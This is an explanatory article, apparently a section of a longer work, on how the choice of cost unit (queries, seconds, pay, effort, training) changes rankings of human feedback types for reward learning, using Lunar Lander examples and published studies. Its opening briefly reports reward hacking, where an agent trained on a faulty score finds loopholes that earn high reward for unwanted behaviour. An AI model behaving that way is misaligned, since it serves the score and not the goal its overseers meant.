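# Choosing the unit of human cost when comparing types of reward feedback

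## Types of reward feedback and ways to count their cost

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program uses what people show or tell it to infer how they want it to behave. It grew out of reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) improves by trial and error and a *reward function* scores each of its actions. An engineer usually writes that function by hand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that this often goes badly because success is hard to define and measure, and an agent trained on a faulty score may find loopholes that earn a high reward for behaviour nobody wanted. Reward learning replaces the hand-written function with a *reward model*, a learned function that scores behaviour or text by how well it fits what people want. The survey traces the modern form of the idea to two groups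 who proposed it independently in 2011. It later became a central step in training large language models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback.

People can tell a learner what they want in several forms, called *feedback types*. Researchers want to know which type is most efficient, meaning which yields the best reward model for the least human cost. They can't answer that without first choosing how to count the cost, and the usual ways of counting give different answers.

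### The running example

Lunar Lander is a small video game that researchers often use as a test bed. *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design* (2019) describes a player controlling a two-dimensional spacecraft, which must land gently in a marked zone. A reward function for the game can be a weighted sum of simple parts. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), these parts include use of the side engine, use of the main engine, crashing and landing safely. A negative weight on use of the main engine discourages the agent from firing it. The *return* of a run is its total reward from the start to touchdown or crash.

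We can know that crashing is bad without asking anyone, but people may want more than a safe landing. In *CRED* (2026), the imagined users have preferences about which side the craft approaches from and how fast it descends. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) sets two quite different goals in the same game, landing softly and staying in the air as long as possible. We cannot tell from the game's physics which of these a given person wants.

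So the program has to ask a person, called the annotator, for feedback. It selects a *query*, which is a request for one piece of feedback. The annotator answers, the program adjusts its reward model to fit the answer, and the agent practises against the adjusted model. Its new runs supply material for new queries. A computer can run thousands of practice landings overnight with nobody watching, but each answer takes a person's time. A person could in principle score every action as it happens, but Kaufmann and colleagues point out that this would demand constant effort, hold up the agent while it waited, and require numbers that people find hard to keep consistent. Much of the field therefore works on getting more out of fewer answers.

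### Six feedback types

In a *demonstration*, the annotator takes the controls and flies a landing. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines a demonstration as a reference for optimal behaviour that does not depend on any earlier run. One demonstration contains a long chain of choices, but, as *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) observes, it constrains the reward only along the path the expert took. For example, a clean landing gives no evidence on whether a hard landing in the zone is better or worse than a soft one outside it. The annotator also has to be able to fly, and even those who can will not always fly the way they would like a machine to.

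A *comparison* requires much less skill. The annotator watches two recorded runs and picks the better one, or calls them equal. The answer gives the order of the two runs but not how much better one is. In a *ranking*, the annotator orders several runs from best to worst. Ranking four landings gives the order of six pairs at once, but the annotator has to keep all four in mind.

A *rating* is a score for a single run, say from 1 to 10. The annotator has no second run to compare it with and must rely on memory to apply the scale consistently, and one person's 6 may be another's 8. The steps of the scale may also be uneven. Baur and colleagues treat ratings as ordered categories with movable boundaries, so a 9 is better than an 8, but the step from 8 to 9 need not equal the step from 4 to 5.

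For a *correction*, the annotator takes a flawed run and supplies a better version, such as the same descent with the engine fired a second earlier. Metz and colleagues require only that the changed stretch be better than the original.

The last type in this list is *marking the good part of a run*. The annotator watches one landing and marks where the flying turns from good to bad, for instance when the craft begins to tilt. Kaufmann and colleagues find this method attractive because a couple of marks label every moment of the landing. Other types of feedback include emergency stops and comments in ordinary language.

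### How a comparison becomes training data

A click on the left-hand video is not yet a number. The standard bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the probability that a person prefers run A to run B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

*R*(A) is the return that the reward model assigns to run A, and β is the annotator's reliability. When β is 1, the probability that the annotator prefers run A is 50% if both runs have the same return, about 73% if A's return is one point higher, and about 95% if it is three points higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual answers as probable as possible. The less probable an answer was under the model, the more it changes the model. The formula uses only differences in return, so comparisons alone cannot fix the zero point of the reward scale.

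The same formula can be used for several other feedback types. Metz and colleagues treat a correction as a comparison in which the corrected run beats the original, and a demonstration as a comparison in which the demonstrated run beats random behaviour. They use ratings directly, with training that reduces the squared difference between the predicted score and the score given.

When annotators split evenly over two landings, the landings may be about equally good, or one craft may have burned twice the fuel in a video that shows no fuel gauge. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an even split implies the first case, which is a problem for counting cost. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) separates the two cases by letting β vary from query to query with the annotator's attention. If δ is the true difference in value, the number of answers needed to tell which run is better grows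 in proportion to 1/(β²δ²). If lower attention halves β, the learner needs four times as many answers. On this model, the value of a thousand comparisons depends on how much of the relevant difference the annotators noticed.

### Annotators made of software

Collecting answers from people is slow and hard to repeat, so many experiments use a *simulated annotator*, a program that answers queries from a known reward function or stored human scores. The experimenter hides the true reward from the learner and checks at the end how much of it the learner has recovered.

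Metz and colleagues use a program to generate each type of feedback. For ratings, the program divides the range of returns into ten equal bands and reports which band a run falls in. For comparisons, it picks the run with the higher return and skips pairs whose returns are too close. Demonstrations come from agents already trained on the true reward. For corrections, such an agent restarts from where the flawed stretch began, and the program keeps the new attempt only if its return is higher. To imitate human error, the program adds random noise, scaled similarly for every type.

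Simulating annotators gives the experimenter control over everything except human cost. A simulated annotator produces a demonstration about as easily as a comparison, and it needs no wages, rest or training. On its own, such an experiment can measure human cost only by the number of queries. Any other unit requires data from people.

### Five units of cost

**Queries.** The most common unit is the plain count of requests, whatever their size or difficulty. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 publications on robots that learn from people and found that the number of data points was the most studied measure of the feedback itself. The count is useful to algorithm designers because it does not depend on the interface or on who took part, and another laboratory can reproduce it exactly. It may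 be all a designer needs to test whether a new rule for choosing comparisons beats an old one, provided both rules produce comparisons of similar difficulty. It is much less informative across feedback types, because a glance at two videos and a full landing flown by hand each count as one query. Researchers can also disagree about how to count, since a run with two dividing points could count as one query, two marks or fifty labelled moments.

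**Seconds.** Counting time puts quick and slow types of feedback on one scale. *Beyond Labels* (2026) defines the cost of a query as the expected number of seconds an annotator needs to answer it. This is the natural unit when a volunteer has offered a fixed amount of time, such as an hour. The experimenter still has to decide which time to count. Time spent watching the videos surely counts, but it is less clear whether to include time spent waiting for the computer to prepare the next query. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) records the time people spend giving feedback as human burden and lists waiting time separately, although the volunteer loses both. Counting seconds also treats everyone's time as the same, and an easy minute as equal to an exhausting one.

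**Money.** A laboratory that pays for its data will usually want the cost in money, which can reflect that a test pilot's hour costs more than a student's. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, note that some tasks, such as judging computer code, need scarce experts, while large parts of the population can do others. The cost depends on the time worked if annotators earn an hourly wage, and on the number of queries if they earn a flat rate per task. Under a flat rate, slower annotators earn less per hour. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) describes crowd workers paid this way, whose effective hourly pay rose with the number of tasks they finished. At an invented rate of 5 cents per comparison, a worker who takes 10 seconds for each earns $18 an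 hour and one who takes 20 seconds earns $9, while the laboratory pays the same 5 cents. A cost in money also leaves out the time of unpaid volunteers.

**Mental effort.** This unit covers how much of a person's attention and working memory a task takes. Researchers measure it with a questionnaire, most often the NASA Task Load Index, in which people rate the demands of a task they have just done, or by how much worse people perform on a second task done at the same time. Effort and time tend to rise together, and Metz and colleagues place both under a single quality they call ease, but a minute of watching landings takes less effort than a minute of flying one. Volunteers care about effort because they can leave, and algorithm designers should care about it if tired people give worse answers. Effort is hard to total because a questionnaire score describes a session, and nobody knows how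 to add up such scores over a thousand queries or convert them to dollars.

**Training.** An annotator may have to learn to fly the lander, or study what separates a 6 from a 7, before giving a usable answer. Training is a *fixed cost*, incurred once, like building an interface. The other four units mostly describe *marginal cost*, the cost of one more answer. Two hours of flying lessons may be trivial to a laboratory that will collect demonstrations from the same people for months, but they rule out demonstrations from a volunteer with one free hour. Training cannot be the only unit because it leaves out all the work that follows, and it has to be expressed in hours or money before it can be added to the other costs.

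### The horizontal axis of a learning curve

Experiments in this field usually report a *learning curve*, which plots the learner's performance against the amount of feedback it has received. Performance might be measured by the share of safe landings or by how closely the learned reward tracks the true one. Readers can use the curve to find the performance reached with a given amount of feedback, or the amount of feedback needed to reach a given performance. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) does the second when it converts its curves into the percentage of situations that someone must label.

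The result of a comparison depends on what the horizontal axis measures, which the experimenter chooses. Changing the axis from queries to seconds stretches each curve horizontally by the time one answer takes, which differs between feedback types. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* argues for using feedback time because its simple labels take less time than its comparisons. Some methods make the choice explicit. For example, the algorithm in *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) selects the feedback type as it runs, using a cost for each type that the designer can set.

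A *count-matched comparison* gives each feedback type the same number of queries. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), for example, uses five per type to examine learning from little data. A *time-matched comparison* gives each type the same amount of human time. Suppose comparing two landings takes 10 seconds and flying one as a demonstration takes 60. A count-matched design with 100 queries per type then requires about 17 minutes of comparing and 100 minutes of flying. A time-matched design with an hour per type collects 360 comparisons and 60 demonstrations.

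An experimenter can match the time people spend on each type of feedback by stopping them after an hour, or by estimating the time as the number of queries multiplied by the average answer time. The second method is cheaper and works with simulated annotators, but it assumes that the three-hundredth comparison takes as long as the average one.

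## How a change of unit reverses a ranking

Suppose a laboratory wants to teach the lander what one person counts as a good landing, and either 40 demonstrations or 200 comparisons would bring the reward model to the same accuracy. Each demonstration takes a skilled pilot 60 seconds, at $60 an hour. Each comparison takes a less specialized worker 10 seconds, at $15 an hour. The last row of the table adds a $45 course that teaches the people making comparisons what to look for. All these figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

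| Unit of cost | 40 demonstrations | 200 comparisons | Cheaper type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 40 | 200 | Demonstrations |
| Time | 40 minutes | 33 minutes | Comparisons |
| Pay | $40 | $8.33 | Comparisons |
| Pay and training | $40 | $53.33 | Demonstrations |

Demonstrations rank first when human cost is measured in queries, but not when it is measured in time or pay. They rank first again once training is included. The learner and its accuracy are the same in every row, so two research groups could publish opposite recommendations from this one experiment without either making a mistake.

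### The cost-ratio threshold

Simple algebra shows when such a reversal happens. It starts from *information gain*, the expected fall in the learner's uncertainty about the reward after one answer, measured in bits. A choice between two runs has two possible answers, so it yields at most 1 bit, as Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. It usually yields less. If the learner thinks both answers equally likely and the annotator picks the run they truly prefer 90% of the time, the gain is about 0.53 bits. At 75%, it is about 0.19 bits. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car that asks its owner whether to merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. The car can't predict the answer, but it learns almost nothing from it because the owner can't tell the two speeds apart.

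Let *G* be the information gain from one answer and *c* its cost. Type A yields more information than type B for each unit of cost when

$$\frac{G_A}{c_A} > \frac{G_B}{c_B}, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad \frac{G_A}{G_B} > \frac{c_A}{c_B}.$$

Type A ranks higher only if its advantage in information (the gain ratio) exceeds its disadvantage in cost (the cost ratio). A change of unit affects only the cost ratio, so the ranking reverses when the gain ratio lies between the cost ratios in the old and new units.

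In the invented example, 40 demonstrations are as useful as 200 comparisons, so one demonstration is worth five comparisons on average. Each counts as one query, but a demonstration takes 6 times as long as a comparison and costs 24 times as much ($1 versus about 4 cents). Demonstrations are therefore the better choice when the two types are matched by number of queries, and the worse choice when they are matched by time or pay.

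Replacing seconds with minutes, or dollars with cents, doesn't change the ranking because it rescales both costs equally. The choice of unit also stops mattering if the gain ratio is extreme enough. If one demonstration had been worth 30 comparisons, demonstrations would have ranked first in queries, time and pay. Reporting the gain ratio therefore lets readers work out the ranking with their own figures for time or pay.

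### Training and the break-even size

The $45 course is a fixed cost, so it enters the rule only when we spread it over the answers it makes possible. Over 200 comparisons, it adds 22.5 cents to each, raising the price of a comparison from about 4 cents to about 27. The cost ratio drops from 24 to 3.75, which is below the gain ratio of 5, so demonstrations now give more gain per dollar.

A larger job spreads the course more thinly. If the job grows by a factor *s*, the demonstrations cost 40*s* dollars and the comparisons cost 45 + 8.33*s*. The two are equal when

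$$s = \frac{45}{40 - 8.33} \approx 1.42,$$

or at about 57 demonstrations against 284 comparisons. Demonstrations are cheaper below that size and comparisons above it. Two laboratories with the same task, staff and wages can thus rank the types differently, and both be right, because one of them has the bigger project.

This calculation assumes that the two counts grow at the same rate. That is reasonable if the laboratory then teaches the lander a second and third person's preferences with the same trained comparers. It is much less reasonable if the laboratory wants greater accuracy about the same person, because the gains from each type of feedback may then shrink at different rates.

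### The gain ratio changes as the learner learns

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* shows how different those speeds can be. In a small grid world, a learner has to find the weights in a reward function using feedback from a simulated teacher who never errs. Each piece of feedback rules out some of the possible weights, and the volume of the remaining set measures how ambiguous the reward still is.

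One comparison rules out the weights on one side of a single dividing line. A demonstration rules out far more, because at every step the teacher's action must be at least as good as each alternative. With five queries of each type, demonstrations leave the smallest volume of possible weights, but nearly all of the reduction comes from the first one. Comparisons continue to rule out weights and catch up by 15 to 20 queries. Very roughly, the first demonstration in this grid world is as informative as 15 to 20 comparisons, while the tenth may be less informative than a single comparison.

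With unlimited answers, comparisons leave fewer possible rewards than demonstrations do, and the study proves that this holds generally under mild conditions. This is because comparisons can establish every fact that demonstrations do and can also rank two bad runs.

Here the ranking reverses even though the unit stays the same. The gain ratio of 5 in the invented example can only be an average over a job of a particular size, and an experiment that stops after five queries may measure a very different ratio from one that stops after a hundred. The proof about unlimited data doesn't help someone with a budget, because no budget covers unlimited answers, whatever unit it is measured in.

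### A simulated test of the threshold

*QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) builds the cost-ratio threshold into an algorithm for multi-objective optimisation, the search for the best compromise between conflicting goals, such as the weight, price and strength of a car part. The algorithm has to learn how much each goal matters to the decision-maker by asking questions. It can ask for a comparison of two outcomes, or for an *indifference adjustment*, in which the person states how much one goal would have to change to make the two outcomes equally good. For the lander, it would ask how much fuel landing B would have to save for you to like it as much as landing A. The answer is a number and can carry more information than a comparison.

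Before each step, the algorithm simulates possible answers to estimate how much information it would gain from a comparison and from an adjustment, then divides each gain by its cost. It can also use its budget to test a new design. Burnat sets the cost of a comparison at 1 and that of an adjustment at 1.15, based on an experiment with people. With these costs, the algorithm prefers an adjustment only if it expects at least 15% more information from it. The decision-makers in QUIVER are simulated.

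Burnat then varies the cost of an adjustment on a standard test problem with three goals. When an adjustment costs the same as a comparison, adjustments make up 23% of the questions. Their share falls to 13% when an adjustment costs 1.5 times as much as a comparison and to 10% when it costs 3 times as much, which is the direction the threshold predicts. But Burnat also claims that these experiments confirm a crossover at a cost ratio of about 2, and concludes that an adjustment carries about twice as much information as a comparison.

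The shares do not support this. If an adjustment always carried twice the information, the algorithm would select only adjustments at cost ratios of 1.0 and 1.5, and only comparisons at 3.0. But at equal cost, where the algorithm selects whichever question it estimates to be more informative, 77% of the questions were comparisons. The share of adjustments starts below half and falls as the cost ratio rises, so there is no crossover at 2 or anywhere else in the range tested. Burnat acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that comparisons dominated at every cost ratio.

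The gain ratio seems more likely to vary from question to question. A comparison yields almost no information if the algorithm can already predict the answer, while an adjustment on the same two outcomes still yields a number. On this reading, an adjustment was worth less than one comparison most of the time, and more than three about one time in ten. A change in human cost then shifts the mix of adjustments and comparisons gradually rather than all at once. Burnat also sorts the numerical answers into 15 bins before computing their information, because a continuous answer can otherwise appear to carry too much. A different number of bins might give a different gain ratio.

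A further experiment lets the price rise as the decision-maker tires:

$$c(n) = c_0\,(1 + \alpha n)$$

Here *c*₀ is the starting cost of an adjustment, *n* is the number of adjustments so far, and α sets how fast the person tires. With α at 0.05, the cost doubles after 20 adjustments. As Burnat raises α from 0 to 0.15, the share of adjustments falls from 62% to 55%, and the total number of preference questions falls from 159 to 70. The formula assumes, without measurement, that only adjustments tire the person, that each one adds the same amount of tiredness, and that rest never helps.

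These numbers are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Without fatigue, the share of adjustments is 62% here but 20% in the main results for the same problem, where the algorithm asked only 36 preference questions. Burnat does not explain the gap. If the starting price is again 1.15, then with α at 0.15 the 38th adjustment costs as much as 7.5 comparisons. Yet adjustments still make up more than half of the questions, compared with 10% at a constant price of 3. These problems do not affect the threshold, which follows from algebra, but they mean that QUIVER cannot provide a reliable figure for how much more an adjustment is worth than a comparison.

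### Dividing by cost or subtracting it

QUIVER divides gain by cost, whereas Bıyık and colleagues subtract cost from gain and have their robot ask the question with the largest difference. Subtracting seconds from bits requires someone to decide how many bits a second of the annotator's time is worth. Division doesn't require this conversion, because bits per second is already a meaningful quantity. In *An Analytic and Empirical Evaluation of Return-on-Investment-Based Active Learning*, Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2015) suggest that the difficulty of converting between units is part of why researchers who could include costs in their experiments often leave them out.

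Division and subtraction can rank the same data differently. Suppose a demonstration yields 2 bits in 60 seconds and a comparison yields 0.4 bits in 10 seconds, which keeps the invented gain ratio of 5. Division ranks the comparison higher, at 0.040 bits per second against 0.033. Under subtraction, the ranking depends on the exchange rate. If a second is worth 0.01 bits, the demonstration ranks higher, with a net gain of 1.4 bits against 0.3. If a second is worth 0.035 bits, the comparison ranks higher, with a net gain of 0.05 bits against a net loss of 0.1. The ranking switches at 0.032 bits per second. A designer who subtracts can therefore reverse the ranking by putting a higher value on people's time, without changing the unit.

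Which method is better depends on what is scarce. If a volunteer has offered an hour, division makes sense, because the minute needed for one demonstration could instead produce six comparisons and up to 2.4 bits. If there is room for only one more question and the annotator's time has a known value, subtraction is better.

Haertel and colleagues work out when division gives the best possible result, meaning the largest area under a curve of benefit against accumulated cost. They find four sufficient conditions:

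- Cost and benefit are uncorrelated.
- Neither the cost nor the benefit of an item depends on the order in which people annotate the items.
- The label of one item does not depend on the labels of others.
- The estimates of cost and benefit are proportional to the true values.

They tested some of this on a program that learns to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. The annotators were simulated, and their speed came from a model fitted to recorded answer times. Cost and benefit were weakly correlated early in learning and hardly at all later. The estimates of cost were fairly good, but the estimates of benefit were considerably worse. They did not test the condition about order, but they expect it to fail because the program learns little from a second sentence much like the first. A second landing much like the first must also add little.

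When the algorithm was given the exact cost of each sentence, it beat random selection even if it treated all sentences as equally beneficial. When it had to estimate the costs under the same assumption, it did much worse than random selection. Because the sentences differed only in estimated cost, it selected the shortest ones and learned very little from them. A reward learner with poor estimates of information gain could fail in the same way, by requesting whatever feedback is quickest to give.

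### When to stop asking

Dividing a question's expected gain by its cost can rank questions but can't show when to stop asking, because the ratio is positive for any question that teaches the learner anything. Subtracting the cost from the gain provides a stopping point. In the method of Bıyık and colleagues, the robot first collects demonstrations and then asks for comparisons until even the best available question would cost more than it is expected to yield.

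They prove that this is the right moment to stop asking. Information has diminishing returns, so on average an answer adds no more after other answers than it would add now. A question not worth asking on its own is therefore not worth asking as part of a longer series. If the best single question loses 0.1 bits after costs, a series of ten loses at least 1 bit on average.

The stopping rule is equivalent to a minimum information rate. If a second is worth 0.035 bits, the robot should keep asking only while some question yields more than 0.035 bits per second. A person must therefore still set an exchange rate between bits and seconds to decide when the robot should stop, even if questions are ranked by dividing bits by seconds. Like the costs in *INQUIRE*, this rate is set by hand.

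The cost formula used by Bıyık and colleagues favours comparisons in which the two runs differ mainly in one respect, on the theory that these are easier to interpret, and adds a constant that sets the overall level. They chose the constant by simulation rather than from anyone's wages or patience. For each of 100 simulated users, they found the value at which the robot would have stopped just as its learning levelled off. They then tried the average on 100 new simulated users, and the robot stopped close to the best point. This is good evidence that the rule works once the constant is right, but it is no evidence about what the constant should be for a real person.

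Counting only answer times can also miss much of the time people spend giving feedback. Bıyık and colleagues had 15 people train a real robot arm, and one of the two conditions used one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The computer took about 45 seconds to prepare each comparison, so participants in that condition waited about 11 minutes in all, and several complained about the wait.

### What theorems about the number of queries establish

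Theorists often study feedback by proving how many queries a learner needs. Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, analyse a learner that first explores its environment without any reward and then asks a person whether selected actions are good or bad. They prove that, with high probability, the learner reaches a nearly optimal policy after a number of queries that grows no faster than

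$$\frac{H\,d^2}{\Delta^2},$$

leaving aside a constant and some slowly growing terms. *H* is the number of steps in a run and *d* measures how complicated the reward function may be. Δ is the annotator's margin over a coin flip, which is 0.3 for someone who answers correctly at least 80% of the time. If that falls to 60%, Δ is 0.1 and the bound becomes nine times as large. The proof assumes that the margin holds for every question and that the learner's family of models includes one that describes the person's answers correctly.

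The formula does not include the complexity of the environment's physics or the precision required of the final policy, so a harder game may need many more practice runs without needing more human answers. In one of Kong and Yang's simulations, the learner took about 2,000 steps in its environment but needed only about 150 answers. In another comparison, choosing the questions carefully cut the number of answers from about 200 to about 70. Both methods ask the same kind of question, so the saving in time should be similar.

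The bound alone does not show which feedback type takes less time, because it has no term for seconds. Multiplying it by the average time per answer would give only an upper limit on the time needed, and the type with the lower limit is not necessarily faster. The time per answer and Δ may also be linked, if people who hurry make more mistakes.

A theorem with a floor as well as a ceiling ought to do better. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, prove one for ratings and comparisons. The learner has to estimate the quality of *d* items from *n* answers, with random noise of variance σ² in each answer. For ratings, the average squared error per item is exactly *d*σ²/*n* in the worst case, given the best possible method of estimation. For comparisons, it lies between

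$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\sigma^2}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\sigma^2}{n},$$

where κ depends on how far apart the items are relative to the noise and is never more than 1/4. Both errors shrink at the same rate as answers accumulate, so neither type gains an advantage just because the job is large. The decision comes down to how noisy each type of answer is, and to the constants.

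The theorem's constants are only loosely bounded. Even with κ at 1/4, where the bounds are tightest, the multiplier for comparisons can be anything from 0.0002 to 80. If ratings and comparisons were equally noisy, comparisons could need anywhere from one five-thousandth as many answers as ratings to 80 times as many under the theorem. If a rating takes twice as long as a comparison, the threshold moves by a factor of 2, but the range spans a factor of 400,000. The true range is surely far narrower. In simulations for *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a later version of the paper, the multiplier came out between 0 and 9. That range is still too wide to show whether a twofold difference in time changes the ranking, and the paper leaves the exact boundary between the two types to future work.

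The 2015 paper also considers questions in which people pick the best of several items instead of the better of two. The number of items changes the constant but not the rate at which the error falls. Watching four landings takes about twice as long as watching two, so whether the extra time is worth it depends entirely on the constant, even though a theorist would treat the two kinds of question as equivalent.

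## Comparisons by number of queries with simulated annotators

The theorems don't specify the constants, so researchers estimate them by experiment, usually with simulated annotators because these answer immediately and the true reward is known. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a standard test for learning from comparisons. It covers two algorithms, four tasks and six kinds of simulated annotator, with ten runs of each combination, or 480 training runs in total. If each run needed only half an hour of human answers, the test would take 240 hours of someone's time, and another 240 after every change to the algorithms. Knowing the true reward also lets Lee and colleagues score a trained agent by how much of it the agent collects.

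### Human and simulated answers side by side

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), an influential early experiment, used both human and simulated annotators. Paid contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. They averaged 3 to 5 seconds per query, and each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. In parallel runs, a program picked whichever clip had the higher true reward. For simulated robots, the paper compares results from 700 human answers with results from 350, 700 and 1,400 simulated ones.

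On Atari games, human answers often worked only about as well as 40% fewer simulated answers. At that rate, it takes 1,000 human answers to match 600 simulated ones, so people would have to answer two-thirds more queries than a simulated annotator. The driving game Enduro was an exception, where human answers worked better than simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human feedback can beat the true reward when people give credit for progress towards the goal, which makes the reward easier to learn from.

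Annotators' habit of rewarding progress can also do harm. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), human feedback beat simulated feedback only in Beamrider. The two performed similarly in most games, but human feedback did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The annotators' attempts to reward progress had taught the reward model the wrong goal, and Montezuma's Revenge was also very sensitive to labelling errors.

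There is thus no single discount for turning simulated answers into human ones, even for comparisons. The discount for demonstrations could be different again, which would change the gain ratio. Suppose that a simulated demonstration is worth five simulated comparisons, but that human comparisons lose 40% of their value and human demonstrations lose 70%. The gain ratio then falls from 5 to 2.5. (The 70% is invented.)

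Christiano and colleagues also show how far query counts can differ from human time. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole runs. Christiano and colleagues used short clips instead and collected about 100 times as many comparisons in less than 10 times the human time, so a query count would make the new method seem about 100 times as demanding. They also found that people compare short clips nearly as fast as still moments, and that the clips are considerably more useful to the learner.

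### Programs that imitate human error

The program in Christiano and colleagues' experiments never makes a mistake. B-Pref keeps a perfect annotator as a baseline and adds five imperfect ones, each with one human weakness:

- It chooses at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so it often errs on close pairs.
- It gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however easy the pair.
- It remembers the end of a clip best. Each step further back counts 10% less, so a moment 22 steps before the end has about a tenth of the weight of the last one.
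- It calls two clips equal if their rewards are close.
- It skips a pair if neither clip shows anything good.

Both algorithms coped well when the simulated annotator declared ties or skipped pairs, but often did badly when it gave wrong answers. On the harder task of making a four-legged robot walk, the annotators that skipped pairs or declared ties were more useful than the perfect one, which always picked a winner.

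A small increase in annotators' error rate can make the learner much less successful. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to press a button, using comparisons from a program. When the share of wrong answers rose from 10% to 15%, an existing method's success rate fell from 16% to 2.3%. Their own method starts from a rough hand-written reward and corrects it with comparisons. The success rate of the version that performed best at 10% errors fell from 98.8% to 46%. If people make slightly more mistakes with one feedback type than with another, equal query counts may hide a large difference in how useful the answers are to the learner.

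B-Pref simulates annotators' errors but not the time they take. A person who skips a pair has still watched both clips, so the skip may take nearly as long as an answer. The five weaknesses it simulates also apply only to comparisons, so an experimenter who wants to simulate a clumsy demonstration has to invent a separate model.

### INQUIRE and its four simulated problems

INQUIRE, the algorithm that selects a feedback type before each query, allows a more direct comparison of types. Fitzgerald and colleagues tested it on four problems. In one, the learner has to find eight hidden numbers. In another, it controls a simple moving system whose reward has eight weights. The third is a version of Lunar Lander whose reward has four weights, for the craft's angle, speed, distance from the pad and final position. In the last, the learner places pizza toppings for someone who wants them evenly spaced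 and only on the left half.

A program, which Fitzgerald and colleagues call an oracle, answers all the queries:

| Feedback type | How the program answers | Cost set by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Generates a batch of random runs and returns the best | 20 |
| Correction | Generates runs at least as good as the learner's, then returns the one with the best trade-off between higher reward and small change | 15 |
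| Comparison | Picks the run with the higher true reward | 10 |
| Yes/no answer | Says yes if the run would rank in the top quarter of a random batch | 5 |

A demonstration in this Lunar Lander is therefore the best of many random flights, which may be worth less than a good pilot's landing. On the other hand, the query count leaves out the flights the program discards.

*Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023) uses runs of 20 queries. After each query, it measures the angle between the learned and true weights, and how well an agent using the learned weights performs in ten test situations. It repeats this ten times, keeping the same true reward for each problem but varying the starting situations and the learner's initial guesses. The results therefore describe one simulated person's preferences in each problem.

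With equal costs, INQUIRE almost always used one demonstration query and then comparisons, with an occasional further demonstration in Lunar Lander. In the search for hidden numbers, demonstrations were unavailable because one would reveal the answer. INQUIRE used corrections for the first 14 to 18 queries of that task and comparisons after that.

INQUIRE asked many more yes/no questions when it used the hand-set costs. It asked them early in the moving system, midway through the search for hidden numbers, and throughout Lunar Lander.

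On average across the problems, INQUIRE learned better than learners limited to a single feedback type, and better than a fixed plan of three demonstrations followed by comparisons. Its advantage was clearest when all 20 queries had to start from the same situation. A second demonstration from the same starting point is likely to repeat the first, so a learner limited to demonstrations soon stops learning. INQUIRE also had the best average result in plots of accuracy against accumulated cost.

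That last result depends on the four costs, which Fitzgerald and colleagues offer only as an example and which some measured answer times contradict. A total cost of 100 allows 5 demonstrations, 10 comparisons or 20 yes/no answers. Doubling the cost assigned to a yes/no answer would halve the number of answers that learner gets for the same total, even though the algorithm is unchanged.

### The logarithm in INQUIRE's cost rule

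INQUIRE does not divide information gain by cost. It divides by the logarithm of cost:

$$\text{score} = \frac{G}{\log c}$$

The logarithm greatly reduces the effect of cost differences. A demonstration costs four times as much as a yes/no answer, but log 20 is only 1.86 times log 5. The table shows how many times as informative the more expensive type must be for each rule to select it.

| More expensive type against cheaper type | INQUIRE's rule | Plain division |
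|---|---|---|
| Demonstration against yes/no answer | 1.86 | 4 |
| Correction against yes/no answer | 1.68 | 3 |
| Comparison against yes/no answer | 1.43 | 2 |
| Demonstration against comparison | 1.30 | 2 |
| Correction against comparison | 1.18 | 1.5 |
| Demonstration against correction | 1.11 | 1.33 |

Plain division would change the choice whenever the gain ratio lies between the two numbers in the same row. For example, if a demonstration offers 2.4 bits and a yes/no answer offers 0.8, the gain ratio is 3. INQUIRE selects the demonstration, whereas plain division would favour the yes/no question.

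Every such change favors the less demanding type. INQUIRE's yes/no questions would therefore stay, but many of its comparisons might be replaced. A comparison yields at most 1 bit, so plain division would never select one when some yes/no question offers more than 0.5 bits. Under INQUIRE's rule, that threshold is 0.70 bits. The published charts show which types INQUIRE selected but not the information gain behind each choice, so we cannot count how many choices would change.

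Because of the logarithm, INQUIRE's rule can also rank queries differently in minutes than in seconds, which plain division would not do. If the costs of 20 and 5 were minutes, converting them to 1,200 and 300 seconds would shrink the demonstration's disadvantage from a factor of 1.86 to 1.24. If they were seconds, converting them to fractions of a minute would make both logarithms negative, and the rule would prefer questions that teach the learner very little. Anyone who puts measured times into INQUIRE should replace the logarithm with the cost itself.

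### Six simulated types with 10,000 pieces of feedback each

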